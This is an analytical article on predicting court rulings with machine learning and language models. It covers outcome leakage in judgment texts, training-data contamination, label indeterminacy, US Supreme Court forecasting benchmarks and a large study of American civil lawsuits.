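*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 56 cases. The model got about 45 right (80.4%). The system first finds each point the Supreme Court itself decided and the last sentence that looks like a ruling. The model then summarises what the court held and compares this with what the appellant wanted. This is close to outcome identification, so most of the 11 errors probably come from the model or the labels and have little to do with how predictable the court is.

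INLegalLlama, a model trained on Indian legal documents, scored 72% on these cases in Nair and Anish's comparison. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) reports an F1 of about 90% on judgment prediction for the same model. The difference presumably comes from the test cases or the input. None of these models is close to the best available in late 2026, which would very likely read the same judgments more accurately. That would raise the classification scores but would not make future rulings easier to forecast.

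### How the result gets into the facts

Suppose a prisoner complains that guards beat him, and the state replies that he fell. Before the ruling, the file contains both stories. Each side revises its account in response to the other, and witnesses may change theirs at the hearing. The court then decides whom to believe and which legal rule applies, and leaves out facts irrelevant to that rule.

The facts section of a judgment is finalised only after the court has decided the case. If the court found a violation, the section may describe the applicant's bruises, the doctor's report and the authorities' failure to investigate. If it found none, the section may dwell on the investigation and mention the bruises in passing. Every sentence could be true in both versions, and a reader could still guess who won. Medvedeva and McBride give this general account of why the facts in a judgment are a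 poor substitute for what was known before the decision. At the Swiss court, for example, staff draft the facts together with the legal reasoning and often word them to support it, according to Niklaus and colleagues.

Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Strasbourg court's wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They thought the problem was limited because the court usually takes its facts from national courts, it has to appear impartial, and the parties mostly argue about what the facts mean in law rather than the facts themselves. They called the judgments a crude proxy for applications and briefs, and said the assumption that one could stand in for the other needed more testing. Their defence is reasonable for Strasbourg but would be much weaker for a trial court, where the facts may be the whole dispute. It also mostly addresses the concern that the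 facts are slanted, but an accurate account can still reveal the result through what it includes or leaves out.

Some leakage is cruder. Medvedeva and colleagues report that the 2016 Strasbourg inputs still included arguments by the court that referred to the outcome. Another system, designed by other researchers for fair-trial cases, requires its user to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority, so the user supplies part of the decision.

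The 99% score for French courts comes from a 2017 paper on about 127,000 Supreme Court cases. It attributes its high scores to the predictability of the court. Niklaus and colleagues suspect leakage, because the input was the entire case description, not just the facts. The 2017 paper also split its cases at random.

Medvedeva and McBride conclude that CAIL2018, LexGLUE and ILDC are of little or no use for predicting future judgments. The 12 papers they found with suitable data covered nine courts and reported scores between 56 and 79%. These scores are far below the 98 or 99% reported in other papers, but the gap does not measure leakage, because the papers differ in their courts, inputs and models, and measuring leakage requires testing the same cases twice.

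### The same cases before and after judgment

For each European Court of Human Rights case they studied, Medvedeva and colleagues took the communicated case, which the court publishes before it rules, and the facts section of the final document. They trained the same types of model on each kind of text and tested them on the same later cases. For 2019, their adapted BERT model had an F1 of 0.92 on the facts sections and 0.64 on the communicated cases.

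| Test year | Training cases | Support vector machine, final facts | Support vector machine, communicated case | BERT, final facts | BERT, communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 640 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 976 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 1,386 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 1,806 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 2,264 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

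The 28-point drop in 2019 is the largest in the table. From 2016 to 2018 the drop for the same model was 16 to 18 points, which is probably a better estimate of the usual difference. In 2020 the order reversed because the classification scores fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length and vocabulary of the cases, the mix of countries and the court's policies, and found no explanation.

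The final facts average about 2,000 words, compared with 1,800 for the communicated cases. To see whether this mattered, the researchers cut the final facts to the same length and retrained the support vector machine. The 2019 score rose from 0.79 to 0.83, so length was not the reason. They concluded that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts.

That is likely, but leakage need not account for the whole drop. A communicated case gives only the applicant's story, while the final facts also include the state's side and whatever the court learned from its investigation. A lawyer with both parties' submissions would know much of this before the ruling. The errors also fit this explanation, since the models were much better at recognising violations than non-violations with the communicated cases, and the gap was smaller with the final facts. So the best possible forecast from a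 complete case file might score well above 0.64, though we cannot tell from this comparison how far above.

The table also gives a reason to doubt that progress on classification carries over to forecasting. In 2019, replacing the support vector machine with BERT raised the score by 13 points on the final facts but lowered it by one point on the communicated cases. BERT was better at using something in the judgments that the earlier documents either lacked or did not contain in a form it could use.

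### Shortcuts

A model can also do well by using legally irrelevant features. In the 2016 Strasbourg study, a classifier that read only the procedure section was right about 73% of the time. That section gives details such as the applicant's name and country and the steps taken before national courts. The section on the circumstances of the case, which describes the events, raised accuracy by only three points, to 76%.

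Chalkidis and colleagues tested for this problem. In a case about police violence in Ukraine, one of their models put weight on words such as "concussion" and "bruises", but also on the city of Kharkiv and its prosecutor's office. They then replaced names and places throughout the dataset with general tags and retrained the models. The best model's F1 fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and three of the others changed by less than a point. The fifth, a standard BERT that truncated most cases, scored below the majority baseline both times. Most of the models' success therefore did not depend on the names, although other words in a judgment can indicate which country it concerns.

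In 2022, Santosh and colleagues worked on "deconfounding" classifiers that predict European Court of Human Rights decisions. Legal experts helped them identify information that was statistically predictive but legally irrelevant, and they penalised the models during training for relying on it. With this penalty, the models relied on passages closer to those that experts had marked as important.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is used for. Medvedeva and colleagues kept the names and places in their data because some countries often violate particular rights, and the judges know this too. A forecaster can legitimately use the country, which is known on the day the application arrives. Using it becomes a problem when someone treats the model's score as evidence that the model has applied the law to the facts.

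Sesodia and colleagues tested more directly whether language models can use legal authorities. They gave GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro the facts and procedural history of American negligence appeals and asked them to predict the result. Adding the precedents the court had relied on made little difference. A lawyer would expect precedents to help, so the models either could not apply them or learned almost nothing from the citations alone.

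### Rulings the model has already read

Large language models add another kind of leakage, called contamination. Much of their training text comes from the internet, where courts publish their judgments. That text may therefore include the ruling a model is supposed to predict, even if the researchers removed it from the input.

In *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (2023), Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan give an example from programming. GPT-4 could solve most problems published on a competition website before its training cutoff of September 2021, but failed on newer ones. They infer that it had at least partly memorised the solutions. They add that memorisation is a matter of degree, because a model that has never seen a particular question may have seen a very similar one.

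The Swiss and Indian benchmarks end in 2020 and the 2019 Strasbourg benchmark ends in 2018, so all their cases predate that training cutoff. Splitting the cases by date keeps test cases out of the training data when a model is trained from scratch, but it doesn't help with a language model already trained on both the earlier and later cases.

It is less clear how much the models have memorised. When Sesodia and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to summarise cases from their citations, the models rarely produced more than the citation itself and sometimes guessed the area of law. This is weak evidence that they have not memorised obscure cases. But a citation is a poor prompt for recall, and several pages of the court's own wording could work much better. Medvedeva and McBride recommend a safer test, which is to collect pending cases, record the predictions and wait for the court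 to rule.

### Outcomes that could have been different

The classification benchmarks treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Steging and Zbiegień (2025) question this in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*. Nobody learns whether a defendant who was refused bail would have returned to court, or who would have won a case that settled. They call the labels in such cases indeterminate, a term from earlier work on medical predictions. Label indeterminacy is different from legal indeterminacy, since the law might have required a definite result in the case that settled. It also differs from selection bias, which arises when researchers leave the settled cases out.

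Their experiment used 5,902 Chamber judgments and 191 Grand Chamber judgments on the right to a fair trial. They treated the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's highest formation, as the authority, so a Chamber judgment in a case that never reached it has no certain label, because the Grand Chamber might have disagreed. They compared nine ways of dealing with these cases. The usual one keeps the Chamber's result. Others discard all the Chamber cases, copy the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case, or use the individual judges' votes.

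The choice had large effects. For one Chamber case, the predicted chance of a violation was 0.93 when a single judge's vote for a violation was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when the researchers trained only on unanimous Chamber cases. Steging and Zbiegień examined this case and a similar one and found no clear reason for the disagreement.

These classifiers were weak, however, and a weak model's predictions can vary widely for many reasons. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect prediction scores 100, the standard method scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Training only on Grand Chamber cases raised the Grand Chamber score to between 19 and 23, but the test had only 34 cases and the results varied greatly between training runs.

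The argument also depends on what the benchmark is meant to predict. A Chamber judgment that becomes final is binding, so what the Chamber decided is settled. But someone might also use these labels as a record of what the highest court would have said, or of what the law requires. The labels cannot establish an accuracy ceiling for either of those targets, because nobody knows the right answer for most cases.

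### Studying how courts reason

These datasets have uses other than forecasting. Sesodia and colleagues agree that the Strasbourg facts often reveal the outcome, and consider the data better suited to studying how the court uses precedent and which passages support its conclusions. Medvedeva and colleagues similarly think that classification can help identify the factors that matter to a court. Judges wrote the text after deciding, but this is less of a problem for such work because researchers are partly studying how judges explain their decisions.

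The 2016 classifier associated long prison sentences with findings of no violation, and failures to enforce national judgments with violations. Both patterns agree with the court's case law. Aletras and colleagues also found that the circumstances section predicted outcomes better than the section on legal arguments (76% versus 62%), which they took as some support for the theory that judges respond mainly to facts and less to legal rules. The comparison is weak evidence about how judges decide, as they partly acknowledged, because 360 of the 584 cases had no legal section and the court itself had written the facts.

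Explanations of a classifier's outputs also need checking. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that experts disagreed with the passages that automatic methods selected to explain a Strasbourg classifier's outputs. A model can evidently learn which texts go with which results without relying on what a lawyer would count as reasons.

### Classification scores and the forecasting ceiling

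The invented court discussed earlier had a ceiling of 84.5% because the likelier outcome had a 0.95 chance in 70% of cases and a 0.60 chance in the other 30%, the hard cases. If the wording of the facts section reveals the result in two-thirds of the hard cases, the ceiling for a classifier rises to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 92.5%. A classifier that scored 87% would then beat the best possible forecaster but still fall 5.5 points below the ceiling for its own input.

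Scores of 92% or even 99% on judgment text are therefore compatible with a much lower forecasting ceiling, and low scores do not establish that the ceiling is low. *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions* (Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues, 2023) studied 987 French appeals about whether children should live with their mother, their father or both in turn. Legal experts labelled every segment of the judgments by hand so that the researchers could remove any statement of the decision. The models were right only 48 to 57% of the time when given the facts and the court's reasons, and in some tests the lower court's judgment too. Always answering "mother" would have scored 50%.

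When lawyers and laypeople read the facts and reasons in 100 of the cases, both groups got between 89 and 96% right, so the models' results don't show that custody rulings are close to random. The text contained information that the models failed to use. Apart from sampling error, the highest accuracy possible from a given input is at least as high as any accuracy a person or model has reached with it. Here the human score sets a much higher minimum than the models' scores do, though it applies only to readers who have the court's reasons.

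An average score also doesn't give the chance of winning a particular case. Prakken gives the example of Claudia, who is Italian. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week, it seems 98% likely that she does, until we learn that she is allergic to it. Similarly, if an algorithm that is right in 85% of test cases predicts that a plaintiff will win, the plaintiff's chance of winning isn't 85% when the judge knows something about the case that wasn't in the algorithm's input.

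Sesodia and colleagues want benchmarks on which current models do badly and human experts should score close to 100%. Such expert scores are plausible when the input includes the court's application of the law, as in one version of their task. Another version provides only the facts and the procedural history. Expecting near-perfect scores on that version assumes that competent lawyers would all reach the court's result, and a benchmark with one recorded ruling per case cannot test that assumption.

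## Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court is a good place to test forecasts made before a ruling, because the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument are already public by then, and the same nine justices hear nearly every case. Legal scholars, programmers and amateurs have been forecasting its decisions for more than twenty years.

### Experts, algorithms and a crowd

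Stiglitz describes a contest that Theodore Ruger and colleagues set up before the 2002 term between an algorithm and 83 legal experts. The algorithm used decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions about a case. Its only inputs were six facts about each case: which court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner raised a constitutional claim. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. They made their predictions before oral argument and only for cases in their own fields.

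The algorithm and the experts each got about two-thirds of the justices' votes right, but the algorithm got 75% of the cases right and the experts only 59%. Taking the majority view of the experts on each case raised their score to 66%. The algorithm still did better using only six crude variables and none of the legal arguments, so a good part of the experts' error was reducible.

Ruger's algorithm worked only for the nine justices then on the Court, who had sat together since 1994. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes a model that could work for any group of justices. It was a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data. To predict each term from 1816 on, the model was trained only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000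 case outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' votes.

Katz and colleagues compared their model with a rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten years, which got 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes right. With so many cases, luck can't explain the difference, but even with two centuries of coded data, the model was less than three percentage points more accurate on case outcomes. It also did worse relative to the simple rules after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. Katz and colleagues thought the Court might have become less predictable, but could not tell whether the change was systematic.

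One input was the time between oral argument and the ruling, which is useful because the quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. A forecaster who updates every week can use it, but it isn't yet known to a lawyer on the day of argument. When Stiglitz reran the model on the 2024 term using only what was known at argument, its case accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, the same accuracy as always predicting "reverse".

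Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) added details of the questioning at oral argument to their model and reported correctly predicting 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015. However, they split the cases at random between training and testing, which probably raised the score.

Human forecasters have also improved on the 2002 experts. In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. According to Blackman's *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the best players got up to 85% of cases right. Luck could produce a score that high, so it is limited evidence of a high ceiling. If a thousand players each had an independent 70% chance of getting any case right, the luckiest would probably get 52 or 53 of 60 cases, or close to 88%. Some players do seem skilled, since one won the league in both the 2022 and 2023 terms. The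 aggregate of all players' predictions is a better guide, because nobody picks it after seeing the results. In the 2024 term, it predicted about 80% of votes and 76% of cases correctly.

### A language model trained on the justices' votes

Stiglitz's model starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024. For each case since the 2010 term, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcript. Other language models extracted the main features, such as what was legally at stake, how often each justice questioned each side, and how friendly the questions were. The data contain about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes.

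Fine-tuning then trained Llama to estimate, from these features, the probability that a particular justice would vote to reverse. The training data ended with the 2023 term, leaving the 2024 term for testing. The model received no press commentary, forecasts by others or information about when the Court ruled.

To predict case outcomes, Stiglitz simulates each case 10,000 times. Each simulation draws nine votes using the model's probabilities, and the predicted chance of reversal is the share of simulations in which a majority votes to reverse. A shared random factor pushes all nine justices in the same direction, so their votes are correlated. If each justice has a 0.6 chance of voting to reverse, the chance of reversal is 0.73 when votes are independent but 0.6 when they are perfectly correlated. Stiglitz set the strength of the correlation using separate validation data.

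There is good reason to link the justices' votes when forecasting a case. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the justices' past voting, and got 83% right. Their method ignored what the case was about (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025, *DRAssist*). The result shows how much of the uncertainty about one vote is shared with the others, but it isn't a forecast, because the other votes become known only with the ruling.

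Llama 3.1 came out before the 2024 term opened, so it can't have memorised that term's rulings. But if any of the models that extracted the features had trained on text from after the rulings, it could have given more weight to the argument that won, as a judge may do when writing up the facts. The test would then be partly outcome classification.

All the scores below are for the 2024 term, although the crowd could use more information than the models.

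| Forecaster | Latest information used | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | none | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' algorithm, retrained | before argument | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, retrained | argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without argument data | briefs | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's full model | argument | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | up to the ruling | about 80% | 76% |

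### How much 56 cases can tell us

The model correctly predicted 46 of the test term's 56 cases (82%), compared with 41 for always predicting "reverse". If we treat the cases as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 70% to 90%. That range includes the baseline, the crowd's score and the score of every earlier algorithm.

The model and the baseline, which always predicts "reverse", differed only in the nine cases where the model predicted "affirm". The model was right in seven of these cases and the baseline in two. If both were equally likely to be right in each case, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time. If seven to two is the true ratio, a test would need about 140 cases, or two and a half terms, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

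The lead over the crowd was only about three cases. The crowd was clearly ahead on individual votes, perhaps partly because players can read commentary and change their predictions until the ruling.

The model correctly predicted about 371 of the 501 votes in the test, compared with 328 for always predicting "reverse". This is stronger evidence of skill than the case results, but weaker than the same result on 501 independent votes would be, because votes in the same case are linked.

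The model's Brier score for votes was 0.17. The article compares this with 0.35, the score for predicting reversal with complete certainty every time. That benchmark is easy to beat because the Brier score heavily penalises misplaced certainty. Using the overall rate to give every vote a 65.5% chance of being a vote to reverse would score 0.655 × 0.345, or about 0.23. The model's score is about half the article's benchmark but only about a quarter lower than this one. For case outcomes, the model scored 0.16 and a constant forecast would have scored 0.20.

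Stiglitz also describes 0.17 as close to the scores of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. But a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable.

### What oral argument adds

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without data from oral argument. It predicted 70% of votes correctly, compared with 74% for the full model. It got 40 cases right, while the full model got 46 and always predicting "reverse" would have got 41. It correctly predicted only three of the 15 affirmances, compared with seven for the full model.

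Some of the uncertainty that remains after reading the briefs is therefore reducible, because it disappears a few months later when the justices start asking questions. An earlier, much simpler study supports this. In 2005, Roberts looked at 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time. Neither result shows that oral argument changes the justices' minds, since their questions may only reveal what they already thought.

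Adding argument data raised accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but hardly changed it, or slightly lowered it, for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Without argument data, the model got only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes right. Stiglitz suggests that some justices show their views more openly, and that others, such as Gorsuch, have a legal philosophy too complicated for the model to learn from the other inputs. If the second explanation is right, a better model might predict Gorsuch's votes well from the briefs alone.

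### Which justices are predictable

The model correctly predicted 86% of the votes of Sotomayor and Jackson, the two most liberal justices, but only 67% for Alito and 70% for Thomas, the two most conservative. The lower accuracy for Alito and Thomas is not what we would expect if justices mostly voted according to their ideology, because the most ideological justices should then be the easiest to predict.

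These figures look different once we account for how often each justice votes to reverse. The article doesn't list those rates, but we can estimate them to within about two percentage points from its precision and recall figures.

| Justice | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always "reverse" | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Jackson | 86% | 71% | 15 |
| Roberts | 77% | 73% | 4 |
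| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Kagan | 71% | 65% | 6 |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | 11 |

The model's accuracy on Kavanaugh's votes ranks fourth among the justices, but it was no better than always predicting "reverse". The model improved on that baseline much more for Alito, even though its accuracy on his votes was the lowest in the table. It improved least for Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett, the three justices nearest the middle of the Court, a pattern that fits the ideological theory better than the raw accuracy does. With only about 56 votes per justice, though, many of these differences could be due to chance.

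Stiglitz attributes the conservatives' low scores to their control over which cases the Court takes. Cases on which they all agree leave little to dispute, so the hard cases often divide them. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, for instance, the majority rejected a challenge to a federal agency because the challenger had no right to judicial review, while Alito and Thomas wanted to decide whether the agency had acted lawfully.

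Some errors seem to come from the model relying too much on ideology. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court had to decide whether a law against "false" statements also covers misleading ones. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would side with the prosecution, as they often do. They voted to reverse, possibly because they read statutes literally. This uncertainty may well have been reducible, since a forecaster who knew how they read statutes could have given more weight to the wording.

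### Unanimous cases

The model did somewhat better on unanimous cases than on close ones, but it did worst on cases decided by seven votes to two.

| Vote | Cases | Votes correct (model) | Cases correct (model) | Cases correct (crowd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| 6–2 | 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
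| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 75% | 75% |

The table implies that the model missed three of the 23 unanimous cases, or 13%, but a footnote in the article lists five unanimous affirmances that it got wrong, which would be 22%. Either way, this part of the model's shortfall is hard to blame on differences between judges, because all nine justices, appointed by presidents of both parties, reached the same result in these cases.

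The most obvious explanations for the wrong predictions are model error and missing information. According to the footnote, the model got only one of six unanimous affirmances right. Stiglitz thinks the model found only weak signals in these cases and so predicted the most common outcome. Some of the cases were technical, such as *Kousisis v. United States*, on the scope of a fraud statute. In others, such as *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, the Court avoided a potentially political dispute by ruling on jurisdiction. A model that recognised this kind of avoidance might have done better.

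A case decided unanimously may still have been uncertain in advance, because the vote records only what the justices thought at the end. They discuss each case in private and then circulate draft opinions, so nine people who started out unsure or divided may settle on one result. Stiglitz points out that justices with weak views on a technical question are open to persuasion. If a single good argument in conference could have moved all of them the other way, the outcome was uncertain even though nobody dissented.

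The crowd's results are consistent with both explanations. The crowd had more information and used a different method, and it also got 87% of the unanimous cases right. We can't tell from the totals whether it missed the same cases as the model. If it did, the public record may have lacked whatever decided them. If it missed different ones, combining the two forecasts would have caught some of the errors.

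### From unpredictability to discretion

Stiglitz proposes using predictability to measure how well the law guides people. If a good model can't predict the rulings in an area of law, judges there may be using their discretion instead of following rules. The model correctly predicted 11 of 12 cases about judicial power and all 8 about civil rights, but only 12 of 16 about economic activity and 6 of 10 about criminal procedure. Stiglitz suggests that the areas with low scores might be examples of what Hart called "open texture", where the rules don't settle the case.

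The model made only ten errors, too few to support a strong conclusion. If every case had been equally hard, a given set of ten cases would include four or more of those errors about 7% of the time, and we singled out criminal procedure only after seeing the results.

The scores by area also reflect how often the Court reversed. Six of the ten criminal procedure cases ended in reversal, as did 12 of the 16 on economic activity, so always predicting reversal would have been as accurate as the model in both areas. The model predicted reversal in every economic case. Its 75% accuracy there shows the Court's tendency to take cases it wants to correct, which doesn't help a company find out what the law requires.

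Stiglitz discusses two other explanations for low scores. The model might be worse at some kinds of law, and people facing prison might pursue weak or unusual claims that a business would drop. Stiglitz suggests testing the first explanation by measuring calibration separately in each area of law. This would catch a model that is wrongly confident, but a well-calibrated model can still lack relevant information. Oral argument raised accuracy on votes in criminal procedure cases, so part of the difficulty was missing information.

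On the second problem, Stiglitz replies that we should demand more predictability where people can lose their liberty, whatever kind of claim they bring. That is a reasonable view of what the law should provide, but it doesn't support the original inference that judicial discretion causes low predictability.

The model's successes also pose a problem for the inference. It correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. The Court usually issues its most controversial rulings in June, and Stiglitz thinks they were easy to predict because the justices divided along familiar ideological lines. This probably also explains the high score for 6–3 decisions. These are the cases in which critics most often accuse the justices of following their own values. If the critics are right, discretion here produced very regular outcomes, as Singer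 argued it could. But the votes could also have been predictable because the justices were applying stable but opposed views of what the law requires.

### Whether the Court's cases are close calls

Stiglitz also uses the model to test Priest and Klein's theory that parties settle one-sided disputes and litigate close ones. Earlier tests relied on win rates, but a 50% win rate could mean that every case was a toss-up, or that half were certain wins and half certain losses. The model estimates a probability for each case, which is a more direct measure of how close the case was.

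The predicted probabilities of reversal averaged 0.65, and few were near zero or one. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support the theory, with the probabilities shifted upward because the justices prefer cases they expect to reverse.

Even a well-calibrated forecaster gives probabilities that cluster in the middle when it lacks information, so the clustering may reflect the forecaster's limited knowledge rather than uncertainty in the cases themselves.

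The results suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. According to Stiglitz, the predictions are consistent with a normal curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If those probabilities were correct, we would expect the model to get about 67% of cases right, or 38 of 56, but it got 46. It was also right every time its confidence was at least 75%. Luck may account for some of this, but the cases were probably more one-sided than the model's probabilities implied, which weakens the support for Priest and Klein. The timing doesn't fit their theory either, because the parties must decide whether to settle long before they hear the justices' questions.

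### Forecasts of the 2025 term

General-purpose language models can forecast cases without special training. Stiglitz mentions a 2026 study by Haim and colleagues in which such models got 76 to 82% of cases right for the 2023 term, slightly below the human crowd. That term ended in July 2024, so the result counts as forecasting only for models whose training data end before the rulings came out.

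*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) avoided this problem by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. All four models were released before the term opened in October 2025. They were surprisingly accurate in some respects, but the study found that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of their accuracy on individual justices came from knowing the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than from analysing the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds.

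This resembles the weakness of Stiglitz's model, which did well when the justices divided along familiar lines and badly when they agreed on something technical. Much stronger models have come out since. A fair test of them would have to use cases the Court decides after they were trained, such as those from the term that began in October 2026.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* that results look different for old rulings. They gave newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the facts and the central legal question from 110 Supreme Court cases decided by June 2025. The models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5 did so 97% of the time. Every case had a dissent, so these cases should have been harder than an ordinary docket. The scores don't show whether the models reasoned their way to the majority's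 view or remembered it.

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models could predict a particular justice's vote from an anonymized profile of that justice's legal philosophy. Each case supplied one justice from the majority and one from the dissent. Without a profile, the models had nothing to distinguish the two, so they were right exactly half the time. With a profile, average accuracy rose to 62%. Accuracy rose from 9% to 41% on dissenting justices but fell from 91% to 83% on justices in the majority. A justice's general philosophy evidently carries some information about a vote, but these models could not reliably predict dissents from it.

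There were also forecasts for individual cases from the term. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned police use of warrants to obtain the location records of phones near a crime. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to let police keep using these warrants. Before the ruling, the National Law Review gave the case materials to three commercial legal AI tools and published their predictions. All three predicted reversal in Chatrie's favour, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. One account quoted by Feldman called this result "somewhat surprising". The tools did better than the reporters in this case, but always predicting "reverse" would have done better than the reporters too.

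Prediction markets also took bets on the Court. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The largest legal market of the term was on whether President Trump could impose sweeping tariffs under an emergency powers law. Before oral argument, the price implied about a 40% chance that he would win, and it had barely changed when the main briefs were filed. It fell sharply during the argument and settled at around 25%. The Court ruled against him in February 2026.

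A single case can't show whether 25% was the right probability, but this one illustrates how much a forecast depends on the exact question. Adler points out in *One Question, Two Tariffs* that Polymarket, one of the two main exchanges, combined two legal questions in a single yes-or-no contract. The Court answered both the same way. If the answers had differed, traders could have predicted each one correctly and still not known whether the contract would pay.

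## Forecasting Strasbourg and ordinary courts from early documents

At the US Supreme Court, both sides' briefs are public months before the ruling, and forecasters know which judges will vote. In an ordinary lawsuit, a forecaster may have only the plaintiff's complaint and any other filings so far. Most lawsuits end without a trial, often because the parties settle or the plaintiff drops the case, so a forecaster has to predict the parties' decisions as well as the court's.

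### A hundred thousand American lawsuits

Lera and colleagues conducted the broadest study of lawsuits still in progress. Their random sample contains 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, filed between 1996 and 2022. The cases include 835,190 filings and court orders and range in subject from injuries to bankruptcy.

A language model reads each document, answers a fixed set of questions about it (who is suing, what they want, which motions are pending) and writes a summary of up to 500 characters. Another program turns the summary and the full text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. For each filing, the system finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had already ended when the lawsuit began, and records how often the plaintiffs won them. It also adds the past records of the judge and the law firms.

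This produces 98 features per document. Boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, convert these features into probabilities that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle. To prevent leakage, Lera and colleagues removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date.

The forecasts were correct for 61% of about 143,000 test documents. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%. Across the whole sample, losses are more common than settlements when each lawsuit counts once. The most useful features were the plaintiffs' win rates in similar earlier cases. Lawyers similarly judge a new case by comparing it with old ones.

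The model's most confident forecasts were much more reliable than its average forecast. When it gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and its equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. But only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. When the probability of a plaintiff win was middling, the model was right about half the time.

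Injury and other tort cases were the easiest to predict, while business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest. Cases in state courts were easier than those in federal courts, and cases with a company on either side were harder than those between individuals.

### Entropy as a measure of difficulty

Lera and colleagues compare easy and hard cases using the entropy of each forecast, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the three outcomes with natural logarithms. If the model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. The maximum is 1.10, when each outcome has a probability of one third.

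Entropy doesn't always rank cases by how likely the forecast is to be right. A forecast of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 0.69, which makes it "easier" than the example above, although its best guess is right only 50% of the time instead of 70%. Its entropy is lower because it rules out one outcome completely. Lera and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses with a simpler measure, one minus the highest probability, and with a different model, and found similar patterns.

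### Why more information seemed to help only in easy cases

Lera and colleagues also trained a model that used only simple facts such as the area of law, the types of parties and the status of motions. It was right for 58% of documents, so the text, the similar cases and the records of judges and lawyers together added only three percentage points.

They then sorted the test documents by entropy into fifteen equal groups. In groups of low and intermediate difficulty, the full model was up to nine points more accurate than the basic one. In the hardest groups it had no advantage. The two models disagreed on 45% of the documents in the hardest group, and the basic model was right slightly more often in those cases.

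Part of this pattern, which is the study's central finding, follows from sorting the cases by the entropy of the full model's own predictions. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that hard cases stay hard however much one knows about them. Suppose the basic facts leave 100 lawsuits evenly balanced, and the text of the filings then makes the outcome clear in 50. The full model is confident about those 50, so they count as easy. The other 50, where the text didn't help, count as hard. We would conclude that richer information helps only in easy cases, even though it resolved half of the cases that had looked hard.

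Sorting the documents by the basic model's entropy would avoid this problem. Still, the richer features can't have resolved very many cases, or overall accuracy would have risen by more than three points.

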